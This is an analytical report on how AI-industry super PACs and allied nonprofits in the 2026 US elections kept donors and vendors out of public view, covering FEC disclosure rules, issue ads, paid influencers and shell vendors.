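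The networks' other super PACs may file monthly or quarterly, since their published totals fit both schedules. The choice can hardly have mattered for Think Big and American Mission. By October 14, Think Big had received $24.5 million of its $25 million from Leading the Future, and its only other listed donor, Ron Conway, had been public since January. Before New York's June 23 primary, voters who saw the $8.2 million in ads against Bores could have identified every outside donor the Leading the Future network had reported.

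Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic arm of the Public First network, spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina's March 3 primary, The Intercept reported. She beat Nida Allam by one percentage point, so information disclosed shortly before the vote could have mattered. But for money that came through Public First Action, faster reports would have identified only that nonprofit, which does not plan to name its donors.

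AI company employees gave more than $2 million to the Public First super PAC between April and June, and filing dates may have kept some of their names from the public until after the New York primary. If the super PAC files quarterly and only passed this money to Jobs and Democracy, as Leading the Future does with its affiliates, it did not have to disclose the names until July 15, three weeks after the primary. If it files monthly, it had to disclose its April and May donors by June 20, three days before the primary.

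The clearest case of delay in either network came in the fall. On August 31, the nonprofit Build American AI announced a super PAC, Building the Future, and said the nonprofit had about $50 million on hand, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026) reported that the super PAC would support state and federal candidates. The super PAC began running ads in mid-October, according to Citation Needed.

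On December 1, Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) still had no figures for the group's receipts after September 30. This is consistent with the group filing quarterly and starting to spend after October 14, which would mean it owed no report before the election. The group therefore did not have to name the donors behind its $2.5 million in support of Darline Graham until December 3, a month after the vote. That sum was about 7 percent of the network's federal election spending.

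Building the Future resembles a pop-up in its timing, but voters had two months to learn who had created it. If Build American AI also supplied the money, an October report would have named only the nonprofit.

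## Nonprofits that pass on money without naming donors

A super PAC has to name each of its donors, but it doesn't have to report where a donor got the money. If the donor is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, the report can be complete and truthful without showing voters who originally provided the money. Jobs and Democracy, for example, correctly lists Public First Action as a donor in its reports, but not the people and companies that fund Public First Action.

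A donor gives to a nonprofit, which then gives to a super PAC. The super PAC reports the gift under the nonprofit's name because the law treats the nonprofit as the contributor. Each of these steps is normally legal.

Both Republican and Democratic groups use nonprofits to pass on money without naming donors. Tamarack Aspen, the nonprofit behind the ads for Thomas Massie, is a Republican example. On the Democratic side, at least $26 million of the funding for a cluster of super PACs that spent heavily late in the 2026 campaign came from a nonprofit formed only weeks before, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). A watchdog group has filed a federal complaint about that nonprofit.

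### Rules that might force the names out

A nonprofit whose major purpose is electing or defeating candidates must register as a political committee and name its donors, as a super PAC does. Most nonprofits can avoid this by doing enough other work, such as polling, events and lobbying. The "major purpose" test has no fixed percentage, and applying it also requires knowing the group's other spending, which a nonprofit does not publish until long after the election.

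A nonprofit that does little besides political spending can keep its donors private for years. Conservatives Network, a 501(c)(4), formed during Missouri's 2022 Republican Senate primary, spent more than $600,000 on an ad supporting Eric Schmitt and then went dormant, according to Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Dark Money Group Illegally Concealed Donors*. The center filed a complaint in January 2026 alleging that the group should have registered as a political committee. By then, more than three years after the primary, the public still did not know who had paid for the ad.

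Another rule covers nonprofits that buy election ads themselves. Altman and Kahl (2021) explain in *DC Court of Appeals Affirms District Court Decision* that a 501(c) organization that spends more than $250 on independent expenditures must name everyone who gave it more than $200 in "contributions". For years, however, the FEC's regulation covered only donors who gave to further the particular ad being reported. Donors rarely give to a nonprofit with one ad in mind, so a group could usually avoid naming anyone.

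Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, sued after the Federal Election Commission (FEC) dismissed its complaint about Crossroads GPS, a conservative nonprofit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2018) said the dispute was over undisclosed donors in several 2012 Senate races, and it struck down the FEC regulation at issue. Chief Justice John Roberts put the ruling on hold, but the full Supreme Court lifted his stay three days later, according to the FEC.

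The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in August 2020. According to Campaign Legal Center's *Court Decision Upholds Transparency*, the court found that the regulation conflicted with the statute in two ways. The regulation let groups leave out donors who wanted to support independent expenditures in general, and it ignored a separate duty to disclose gifts made for political purposes. The FEC's page about the case quotes the court as saying that such gifts could include those "aimed only at supporting the recipient's other election-related activities".

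The ruling could have exposed many donors, but the commissioners disagreed about what it required. The FEC removed the invalid regulation in 2022, and three of its six commissioners then published their own reading of the statute. Under that reading, a nonprofit must name only donors who gave specifically for messages that expressly urge a vote. It can leave out donors who made unrestricted gifts, even if it later spends the money on such messages, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Commissioners Issue New Guidance on Donor Disclosure* (2022).

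In a letter to the FEC, CREW (2022) called the three commissioners' position "plainly contrary to law". CREW seems to have the better argument, because the position would again leave out donors who meant to support a group's other election work. The statement did not bind the agency, but the FEC needs four votes to act, so three commissioners could block enforcement.

This rule hardly affects a nonprofit that gives to super PACs. The super PAC buys the ads, so the nonprofit has no independent expenditure to report. A nonprofit that spends $1,000 on its own ad for a candidate may have to name some donors, but giving $10 million to a super PAC that supports the same candidate doesn't trigger that requirement.

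Federal law also bans giving in another person's name, which the Campaign Legal Center alleges happened with Tamarack Aspen. Proving a violation requires showing that the nonprofit was just passing on another donor's contribution, and the evidence is likely to be in private messages and bank records. A nonprofit that is a few weeks old and has no website raises suspicion, but one with well-known leaders and real policy work can respond that it decided for itself how to use its donors' money, which may well be true.

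The FEC is stricter with limited liability companies than with nonprofits. In April 2022, four commissioners said that super PACs would have to follow the same rules as other committees when attributing gifts from these companies, according to State and Federal Communications (2022). Leading the Future lists the founders of Andreessen Horowitz in its reports because of those rules. A nonprofit has no owners, so a super PAC has nobody to list beneath the nonprofit's name.

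A nonprofit's tax return, Form 990, comes out too late to help voters and omits contributors' names. When Public First Action's return for 2026 appears, readers will probably be able to identify Anthropic's donations by their size. They may also learn whether the rest came mostly from a few very rich donors or from many smaller ones, but not who those donors were.

### Public First Action's other donors

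By late October 2026, Public First Action had given $24.3 million to its three super PACs, according to FEC filings Koltai examined. One of them, Public First, then passed most of its money to the other two.

| Recipient | From Public First Action (nonprofit) | From Public First (super PAC) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $15.4 million | $4.0 million |
| Defending Our Values | $7.9 million | $0.3 million |
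| Public First | $1.0 million | |
| Total | $24.3 million | $4.3 million |

The nonprofit therefore supplied about four-fifths of the money that Jobs and Democracy received from its affiliates, and 96 percent of the money that Defending Our Values received from its affiliates. The Public First super PAC depends much less on the nonprofit. The super PAC had paid out $4.4 million, so at least $3.4 million must have come from other sources, including its named donors.

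Anthropic is the only publicly known donor to Public First Action. It gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. In its first announcement, Anthropic (2026) said Public First Action would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. The announcement mentioned no limit on election spending, and some readers probably took the gift as election money. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented it that way.

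Transformer later reported that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using the February gift to influence federal elections. Anthropic (2026) described a broader restriction in its July announcement, saying that Public First Action could not use either donation to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) called the recipient a lobbying organization, which is closer to the company's own description. Neither side has to file the terms of the gifts, so the public has to rely on Anthropic's account of them.

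If Public First Action followed the restriction, all of the $24.3 million came from other donors. Transformer made the same argument when filings showed transfers of only $5.5 million. The total has more than quadrupled since then, and the donors' names are still not public.

The nonprofit also appears to have received large gifts from other donors. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million when the group announced its $80 million total on June 30, a person familiar with the matter told Axios. If so, other donors had given at least $60 million, more than twice what the nonprofit had passed to its super PACs by late October. The $60 million may include a few million dollars that named donors gave directly to the super PACs.

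No public filing confirms the $80 million. Like Leading the Future's announced totals, it may include pledges. Even if the group had already counted Anthropic's July gift, other donors would still have supplied $40 million, more than enough to cover the transfers.

The group also said $20 million of its total had arrived in the previous ten days. Money raised that quickly probably includes some very large gifts, so a few unnamed people could have paid for much of the network's advertising.

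Anthropic's own statement implies that somebody else paid for the Jobs and Democracy ads. But because Anthropic is so prominent, a voter who hears that it funds Public First Action may assume that it paid for them.

### Whether Anthropic's gifts freed up money for elections

One objection to this arithmetic is that money is interchangeable. If Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's educational work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. As a simplified example, suppose other donors give $60 million without restrictions, and the nonprofit will spend $40 million on public education whether or not Anthropic gives anything.

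| | Without Anthropic | With Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gifts from other donors | $60 million | $60 million |
| Restricted gifts from Anthropic | $0 | $40 million |
| Other donors' money needed for education | $40 million | $0 |
| Money available for elections | $20 million | $60 million |

Here Anthropic's gifts triple the amount available for elections, although none of its money goes to a super PAC. This assumes the nonprofit would have done the same educational work without the gifts. If the gifts instead paid for $40 million of extra education, they freed up no money for elections.

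Public First Action might have afforded its transfers to super PACs without Anthropic. With $60 million from other donors, it could have given the super PACs the same $24.3 million and had $35.7 million left. It would have fallen short only if it had spent more than that on other work. It had also sent the super PACs about $15 million by the end of June, three weeks before Anthropic announced its second gift.

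Still, the nonprofit had large projects that restricted money might cover. On July 17 it announced a $15 million effort to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic's money could pay for work like this if the work did not involve candidates' elections. Without that money, the group would have had to choose between some of these projects and some of its election spending.

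Restricted gifts can also help a nonprofit keep its legal status. The major purpose test and the tax rule for 501(c)(4)s both compare a group's election work with everything else it does, so more spending on education leaves room for more spending on elections. Public First Action had apparently raised at least $100 million by late July, and its transfers to super PACs equal about 24 percent of that. Without Anthropic's $40 million, the share would be about 40 percent, still less than half.

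Those percentages are based on money raised because the amount spent is not public. If the nonprofit had spent only $45 million by the election, the transfers would make up more than half of its spending. Outsiders can't work out the real share until the tax return is public, and they would also have to add the cost of any election ads the nonprofit bought itself.

Anthropic's gifts probably allowed the network to do more of everything, including election work, so it is fair to count the company among the sources of the network's political strength. But this does not show that Anthropic paid for the ads, and it does not help voters identify the donors who did.

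### Transformer's criticism and the replies

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, but it declined to discuss its donors, which it said was its general policy. Transformer called it ironic that a group campaigning for openness from AI companies was hiding the source of its own election money. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had given $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) in this way "seems pretty standard".

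Cohen is right that nonprofits commonly pass on money without naming their donors, and Transformer said so too. But knowing that the practice is common doesn't tell a voter who paid for an ad.

The charge of hypocrisy is less convincing. Transformer acknowledged that AI transparency rules are meant to help the public judge dangerous technology, while campaign finance rules are meant to prevent corruption and inform voters. Someone could reasonably want safety reports from AI companies and also believe that political donors deserve privacy. The case for naming the donors rests on what voters need to know, regardless of which issue Public First Action campaigns on.

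Donors can already support the network's election work openly, as Dario Amodei did. Early donors to the super PACs included Cohen and two Anthropic employees, Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren. Some donors who gave to the nonprofit instead may have wanted privacy. Others may have meant to support its policy work and had no say in the transfers.

Leading the Future contains the same kinds of groups as the Public First network, but its major donors give to the super PAC at the top, whereas much of Public First's money enters through the nonprofit. Leading the Future is therefore clearly more open about who funds its super PACs' election ads.

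Transformer also described limits to that openness. Build American AI almost certainly has other donors whose names are private. Perplexity is barred from spending on elections because it is a government contractor, but it gave to Leading the Future through a technically separate company, Perplex AI. At the time of its comparison, Transformer had found only one AI nonprofit passing money to super PACs, Public First Action. The difference between the networks may have narrowed in August, when Build American AI announced its own super PAC.

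### Innovation Council Action

A third AI nonprofit promised to spend on the same scale. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched the Innovation Council in March 2026 with a plan to spend $100 million promoting President Trump's AI agenda during the midterms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). The White House had reportedly disliked AI industry donations to Leading the Future, which supports both Democrats and Republicans. Observers expected the group's nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, to create a super PAC.

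It does not appear to have funded one. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* reports that Innovation Council PAC had existed since October 2025. The PAC listed the same website as the nonprofit, and its treasurer, Charles Gantt, was also an officer and director there. On April 29, Gantt filed to dissolve the nonprofit, then reversed the decision 11 minutes later. The next day he filed to close the PAC.

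A spokesperson told Transformer that earlier reporting on Innovation Council Action's spending and structure was accurate and "never tied to the PAC in question". The shared website and treasurer make it hard to believe that the group and the PAC had no connection, but the spokesperson may have meant only that the group never planned to spend the $100 million through the PAC.

In *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, Hashim (2026) reported on November 6 that the PAC had closed without raising or spending any money, and that Transformer had found no record of the nonprofit giving to other PACs. Transformer could have missed a gift made after October 14 because super PACs did not yet have to report it.

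Hashim wrote that the $100 million "never materialized". The public has no good way to check. A 501(c)(4) that neither gives to a federal PAC nor buys federal campaign ads does not have to disclose even how much it raised and spent until it files its annual tax return. Innovation Council Action might have raised very little, or raised a lot and either kept it or spent it on other work.

A company filing in Utah revealed more about Innovation Council Action than any campaign finance report. It listed three directors. Two are the president and the chief operating officer of Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm founded by White House adviser David Sacks. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a political consultant who manages Vice President JD Vance's relationships with donors. Craft told Hashim that the firm was "not a donor or involved in the group" and that its employees could serve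 on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Directors need not be donors, so the filing does not show who funded the group.

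## Issue advertising and paid influencers

A nonprofit can also spend its money directly on ads, or pay people to post its message. If the message doesn't urge a vote for or against a candidate, the public may never see a report of the spending.

### How one sentence changes what a sponsor must report

In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court worried that the disclosure law would cover ordinary discussion of public issues, because candidates and issues are so closely connected. It therefore limited the reporting duty for speakers that are not political committees to messages that expressly urge a candidate's election or defeat, using words such as "vote for" or "reject". NOTUS presents a similar list of phrases as the whole test, but the FEC's reasonable-viewer test can also cover ads without them. However, an ad that asks viewers to call a lawmaker about a bill usually has a plausible purpose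 besides winning votes.

Suppose that on October 20, 2026, a nonprofit spends $100,000 on an ad about a Representative Doe, who is up for re-election on November 3. The ad begins, "Representative Doe voted to let 50 states write 50 different AI laws. That will cost us jobs."

| Last line of the ad | Where it runs | What the nonprofit files with the FEC |
|---|---|---|
| "On November 3, vote against Doe." | Online video | A 24-hour notice and a quarterly report |
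| "Call Doe and ask for one national AI law." | Online video | Nothing |
| "Call Doe and ask for one national AI law." | Local television | Form 9, within 24 hours |

If an online video asks viewers to call Doe, a candidate, instead of asking them to vote against her, it stays out of FEC reports, although it may hurt her just as much. On television, the same video becomes an electioneering communication. Congress created that category in 2002 to cover ads that avoided phrases such as "vote against," but it included only broadcast, cable and satellite. The FEC's regulation excludes internet messages, including social media posts, and bills to extend the rule online have not become law.

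An ad's wording matters much more for groups like Build American AI and Public First Action than for a super PAC, which has to report all its spending whatever its ads say.

An ad that names no candidate is even further from the FEC's reach, because it is neither an independent expenditure nor an electioneering communication, even if it airs on television the night before an election. Much of the AI advertising by nonprofits names no candidate, so extending the television rule to the internet would not cover it.

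### Build American AI's reserves

By its own account, Build American AI had $50 million in reserves in August 2026. Most of that money is hard to trace. The group's executive director, Nathan Leamer, is a former vice president of the Republican digital firm Targeted Victory, according to Sludge.

The filings show only a small part of the nonprofit's funding coming from the super PAC's named donors, although news reports often imply that those donors paid for it by describing it as an arm of the super PAC. NOTUS seems to say that Leading the Future gave the nonprofit $5 million in 2025, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* cites FEC data showing $500,000. The smaller figure must be right, because Leading the Future raised $50.3 million that year and had $39.3 million left, so it spent about $11 million. Of that, $10 million went to its two affiliated super PACs, leaving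 only about $1 million for everything else.

Later transfers can't account for the $50 million either. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by late October 2026, according to Koltai. Of that, $40 million went to the same two affiliates and $3 million to the Florida committee. That leaves at most about $9 million that could have gone to Build American AI. If the nonprofit had $50 million in August, at least $41 million came from somewhere else.

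No public record shows that the same few investors and executives supplied that money directly, though that would be a natural guess. Transformer wrote that it was unknown whether any AI executives or companies had given to the nonprofit.

### Ads for a national law and for data centers

Some of Build American AI's early ads asked people to enter their contact details to help American AI "beat China." By the beginning of March 2026, the ads had cost $500,000 to $600,000 and drawn 10 million to 12 million views, according to Google and Meta data that Transformer examined. The group then advertised that it had more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, or roughly one supporter for each dollar spent on the ads.

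Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival Public First Action, called Build American AI's list "vaporware", which is probably too dismissive. Transformer points out that the crypto industry used a similar list to persuade politicians and reporters that a "crypto voter" existed, even though few people on it became effective organizers. Build American AI can use its list the same way, for example to generate letters to Congress.

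The people who signed up may not have known what they were supporting. One ad used the line "Congress must act now", which could appeal to someone who wants strict rules, but the group's template letter asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations".

Other ads were more direct, including one in August that warned that innovation "grinds to a halt" when AI rules differ between states (Ecarma, 2026, *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*). Ecarma also found patriotic ads about leading the AI race, and ads that promised "a more inclusive economy" and used stock photos of young Black professionals.

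At the end of August, the group turned to data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. It started in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, Axios and Sludge reported. Data centers were already an issue in Ohio's close Senate race between Jon Husted and Sherrod Brown, and in the race for governor of Wisconsin. An ad that makes voters like data centers could, without naming anyone, help whichever candidate supports them. OpenAI planned large data centers in both Ohio and Wisconsin.

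The ads can also make questionable claims. In one post, the group wrote that the jobs of the people who build infrastructure "are not temporary". Ecarma cites research finding that most of the jobs data centers create directly are temporary construction work, and that even large sites typically need fewer than 200 permanent staff.

The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, has also been setting up advocacy groups across eight states since 2024. They have names such as Virginia Connects and Texas Connects, which viewers could easily mistake for local civic groups. According to Sludge, the groups' ads in five states have had nearly 54 million views on YouTube.

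### $5,000 a video

In May 2026, WIRED reported that Build American AI was behind a paid influencer campaign. The marketing agency SM4 offered lifestyle creators on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI, according to *The Influence Machine*, a Substack essay that summarizes the reporting. The agency wanted creators with left-of-center audiences, particularly women who post about family life. Build American AI supplied the brief and sample scripts about China taking American jobs, including one that ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!"

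IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* described two messages in the campaign, one promoting American AI and the other presenting China's progress as a danger to jobs, privacy and national security.

The agency's offer is strong evidence of who wanted the videos, because it came with a brief from a named sponsor. *The Influence Machine* says viewers would not see who had paid. The offer doesn't show how each creator labeled the finished video, and even a clear "ad" label would not tell viewers who funds Build American AI.

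At that price, $1 million would buy 200 videos, not counting the agency's fee. Build American AI does not have to report any of this to the FEC, because the scripts promote a policy and not a candidate. SM4 could appear on the group's 2026 tax return, since a nonprofit must list its five highest-paid outside contractors that earned more than $100,000. But the return would show a payment to an agency, not the creators or their posts.

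### Rules on labeling a paid post

Two federal agencies have rules on when sponsored messages need a label. The FEC requires a "paid for by" notice on a political committee's public advertising. Other sponsors, including most nonprofits, need one only if the message expressly urges a vote, asks for campaign contributions or is an electioneering communication, so they don't need one for a video about competition with China.

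Even when a super PAC pays an influencer to post on her own account, it is unclear whether the FEC's disclaimer rule applies, because the FEC has no disclaimer rule written for influencers. Since 2023 the rule has covered messages that a sponsor places for a fee on another person's website, app or advertising platform, which clearly includes an ordinary paid ad on Instagram. The super PAC would still have to report the payment to the influencer, though perhaps only under the name of the agency it hired.

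The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has Endorsement Guides that tell people to disclose clearly when a company pays them to promote its product. The guides define "product" to include a company or an industry, so praise for American AI could arguably count. But the guides apply to commercial advertising, and a video supporting a national AI law is political speech with nothing for sale. The FTC also has little authority over nonprofits unless they work for their members' profit.

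The agency and the influencer are businesses, so the limit on nonprofits would not protect them. The guides would plainly apply if a chatbot maker paid a creator to recommend its chatbot, but probably not if a nonprofit paid the same creator to say that America must beat China in AI. Federal law therefore gives viewers less help with the political video, though they have at least as much reason to want it labeled.

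### More than 80 accounts on X

The largest investigation of paid posts about AI is Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on November 16, 2026. It found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI, and connected them to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that works with right-wing influencers. Model Republic's publisher, The Midas Project, is a nonprofit that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies, so it has a side in this fight and more reason to look for paid posts from the industry than from safety groups.

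Model Republic's investigation relied on tracking links in influencers' posts. The influencers posted shortened links that sent readers through an address at mycreator.studio before opening the article. Each address carried one code for the influencer and another for the campaign, so that clicks could be counted. Model Republic found over 8,000 posts with these links, most of them unrelated to AI, and sorted the AI posts into at least two dozen campaigns.

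Many of the mycreator.studio links lead to web pages whose addresses include "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor. An older domain that WIRED had identified as Urban Legend's also sent readers through mycreator.studio. Together, these make a convincing case that Urban Legend ran the campaigns. The firm declined to comment.

The evidence of payment is a little weaker. An archived copy of the firm's software from December 2023 contains an agreement under which influencers earn fees for clicks, sign-ups or similar actions. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer" through Urban Legend. Most of the 80 probably had the same arrangement, but nobody has published records of what each earned.

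Most of the posts gave no sign that they might be ads. Model Republic describes one that was labeled as an ad and mentioned Build American AI. That post is good evidence that the nonprofit was behind one campaign, but it doesn't show who paid for the others.

Some of the campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action. Others defended the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to China. Both organizations benefited, but someone else who shared their views could have paid for the campaigns. The campaigns often described Anthropic and OpenAI as too "woke", which would be an odd message for OpenAI's president to fund. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety line on AI. The firm probably had several clients with different aims.

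Some of the articles may have been ads too. Four of the five from the site Trending Politics were tagged "Sponsored" there. Upward News, which sells editorial advertising, ran an unsigned piece praising chip sales to China, and Urban Legend's first link to it appeared within two and a half hours. A reader could have clicked from a paid post to a paid article without learning who paid for either.

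Model Republic had less evidence for its reports earlier in the year. Its *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* described how conservative influencers began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act in January. The bill would let Congress review advanced chip exports. More than a dozen accounts posted almost identical attacks within 27 hours, and two of them made the same typo. Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* reported that similar posts appeared in February against a Florida bill to regulate data centers. Matching text is good evidence of a shared script, but it doesn't show that anyone paid for the posts, since activists often send supporters something to copy.

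### A news site with an invented reporter

Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, also investigated a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Johnston's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* begins with an email to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy advocacy group Encode. The email came from a "Michael Chen", who does not exist, and asked for Calvin's comments on an AI bill in Tennessee. PauseAI, another group critical of AI companies, says in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that it had received an email under Chen's name in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

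The site had published 94 articles since late December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. A detection tool rated 69 percent of them as entirely machine-written. Such tools make mistakes, but the site's own code is stronger evidence. It included an "AI interviewer" and a button for generating a story draft, so the claim that software did most of the writing looks solid.

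The connection to Leading the Future is much looser. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* traces it through a public relations firm, Novus Public Affairs. Only four posts on X linked to the site, and two came from the firm's president, Patrick Hynes. Novus does work for Targeted Victory, whose chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Leading the Future.

Futurism called this "not a smoking gun", which is fair because consulting firms have many clients and none of these steps is a payment from Leading the Future to the site. Johnston's headline went further, saying that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site. PauseAI went further still, saying the trail seemed to lead back to OpenAI. OpenAI is not among the super PAC's reported donors, although its president is. Plagiarism Today's August headline, *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), was more careful.

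### Ad libraries and the Bellingcat study

Google and Meta publish searchable libraries of the political ads they sell, where anyone can watch an ad, see who bought it and get a rough idea of its cost and audience. An issue ad can appear there even if no one reports it to a federal agency. These libraries allowed Transformer and Ecarma to describe Build American AI's ads.

Data on online ads can also support large-scale research. Researchers at Syracuse University's IDJC used data on Facebook and Instagram ads to estimate that the Biden and Harris campaigns spent $140 million there before the 2024 election and got about 5.2 billion views, which FEC reports don't list.

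However, an ad library names the sponsor but not its donors. It also covers only what the platform sells. When an agency pays an influencer $5,000, the platform receives nothing, so its spending figures leave the payment out. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of large technology companies, collects AI groups' ads in *Elections 2026* (2026) but says there that it can't catalog all of their digital advertising.

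Koltai, a researcher at the investigative organization Bellingcat, used Google's ad library and FEC filings to examine more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against candidates in the 2026 elections. She found the ads and their sponsors in the library, then used the filings to identify which larger group had funded each sponsor. Her links lead to political videos that ran in the United States between January 1 and October 23.

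She found that the ads often didn't mention AI, and that they took opposite positions on President Trump depending on which voters they targeted. Leading the Future's affiliates ran contrasting "MAGA" ads in Utah and Texas. Public First's groups did the same within Texas, where Defending Our Values supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy supported the Democrat Colin Allred.

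A voter would struggle to connect Think Big's ads with American Mission's. Google's ad library lists the two groups as separate advertisers, so searching for one does not bring up the other's ads. FEC filings show that the groups share a funder, but they do not include the content of the ads.

Some political groups have been more misleading than the AI networks. Before the 2024 election, Building America's Future gave Muslim and Arab voters in Michigan one account of Kamala Harris's views on Israel's war in Gaza and Jewish voters in Pennsylvania the opposite one, according to PolitiFact's *Fact-checking Progress 2028*. At least one of those audiences was misled. The AI networks' ads described different candidates, so each ad could be accurate. But voters who saw only one of them could still get the wrong idea of what its funders wanted, which was influence over AI policy whichever party won.

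## Payments routed through shell vendors

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who funds them. Think Big and American Mission, the two super PACs that bought most of the Leading the Future network's election ads, reported that almost all their spending went to two companies with no visible business of their own. The Campaign Legal Center alleges that both are shell vendors, companies that take a committee's payments and pass them to the firms that do the work. If that is true, the filings show who funded the ads but not who made them.

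### Which payments a committee has to list

Federal law requires a political committee to list the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose of each payment. But a committee may hire a media consultant who then pays a film crew, a pollster and a dozen television stations. Neither the statute nor the FEC's regulations specify whether the committee has to list these sub-vendors.

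The FEC answered the question for one campaign in 1983. Walter Mondale's presidential campaign was negotiating with Consultants '84, a Texas company run by two experienced media advisers, to produce its primary ads and buy airtime. The campaign wanted to report its payments to the company and nothing further down the chain. In the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 1983-25* (1983), the commissioners agreed, and they pointed to three features of the relationship:

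- Consultants '84 had its own legal existence, and its principals held no staff jobs with the campaign.
- The two sides were negotiating at arm's length, meaning as independent parties that each looked after its own interests.
- The contract would not demand the company's "full efforts", and the company expected to have other clients.

Consultants '84 was going to handle most or all of the campaign's primary advertising, so the commissioners evidently did not mind that one vendor would receive so much of the money. But they insisted that the campaign describe the purpose of each payment, and the company agreed to keep records of its production and airtime costs for auditors.

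The opinion gave permission on one set of facts but left open what happens when a vendor lacks one of those features, and lawyers have argued about that ever since.

### When the FEC required another name

The FEC has sometimes decided that a campaign should have reported the vendors its own vendor paid. In the 1990s, Steve Stockman's congressional campaign paid a firm called Political Won Stop, which used some of the money to pay other vendors. A campaign official had started the firm, and one of its two principals held a campaign position and presented himself in public as a campaign official. The firm worked largely for the campaign, from the campaign's headquarters. The FEC found probable cause to believe that the campaign had broken the law by not reporting the other vendors, and it settled the case in 1998.

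Woody Jenkins's 1996 Senate campaign hired Impact Mail & Printing to run a computerized phone bank, then learned that the calls showed up on caller ID as "David Duke", the name of a well-known white supremacist. To keep Impact Mail's name out of the campaign's reports, Jenkins had the campaign pay the company through its media firm, Courtney Communications, which had no part in the calls. In a 2002 settlement, the FEC treated the violation as knowing and willful.

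Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign agreed to pay Kent Sorenson, an Iowa state senator, for his support. Both sides believed state rules barred him from taking the money, so the campaign sent it through C&M Strategies, one of its vendors. Sorenson did no work for C&M, and C&M had no control over the money meant for him. The FEC settled the case in 2017. It also found reason to believe that Ron Paul's 2012 campaign had paid Sorenson through a different company.

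These cases support two tests for when a committee has to list a sub-vendor. The first applies when the main vendor is only a conduit, forwarding money for work it has no part in, as with Courtney and C&M. The second applies when the committee and its vendor are too close to deal at arm's length, as in Stockman's case. The FEC's lawyers noted that C&M's only principal also worked for the Bachmann campaign, but the commission's finding relied on C&M's role as a conduit.

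The result can depend on which test is used. Suppose a campaign creates and staffs a company and is its only customer. The company fails the arm's-length test, but if it hires and supervises a pollster, it can plausibly deny being a conduit.

### The complaint against Think Big and American Mission

The Campaign Legal Center filed its complaint with the FEC on May 5, 2026. It covers about $10.65 million in payments between December 2025 and April 2026.

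| | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC that pays it | Think Big | American Mission |
| Registered | Delaware, October 30, 2025 | Delaware, October 30, 2025 |
| Address in FEC reports | A mailbox store in Sparks, Nevada | A mail center in Reno, Nevada |
| Payments received | $6,499,447 | $4,152,882 |
| Share of the super PAC's spending | 96.8% | 95.1% |
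| Other known clients | None | American Mission Florida, an affiliated state committee |
| Work reported | Polling, research, mail, texting, several kinds of consulting, and digital, cable and print ads | Ad production and placement, texting, website services, consulting |

The complaint gives Summit's share as 94.4 percent, which counts only the $4.12 million that American Mission paid Summit for election ads. The higher figure also includes $29,879 in overhead payments listed in the complaint.

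The Campaign Legal Center could find no website or other online presence for either company, and neither super PAC listed any sub-vendors. Lantern alone received nearly $5 million for election ads, about $600,000 for polling and another $600,000 for texting services. The center argues that separate specialists normally provide these services, and that a company only weeks old could hardly provide them all.

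Think Big paid Lantern $20,025 for strategy consulting in each of January, February and March. Several of its other payments are also round numbers plus $25, and one entry is a $25 "payment processing fee". The $20,025 payments look like someone's $20,000 monthly bill with a bank charge added, which would make sense if Lantern were forwarding the money. But Lantern might have billed for its own consultant and added the same charge.

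One $13,500 payment to Lantern has no stated purpose, though the law requires one. The FEC has pursued committees over how they report purposes as well as payees. It found reason to believe that Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign had misreported payments to a law firm as legal services when the firm used the money to buy opposition research. Most of Think Big's descriptions, such as "polling" and "direct mail production", are specific enough to avoid that objection.

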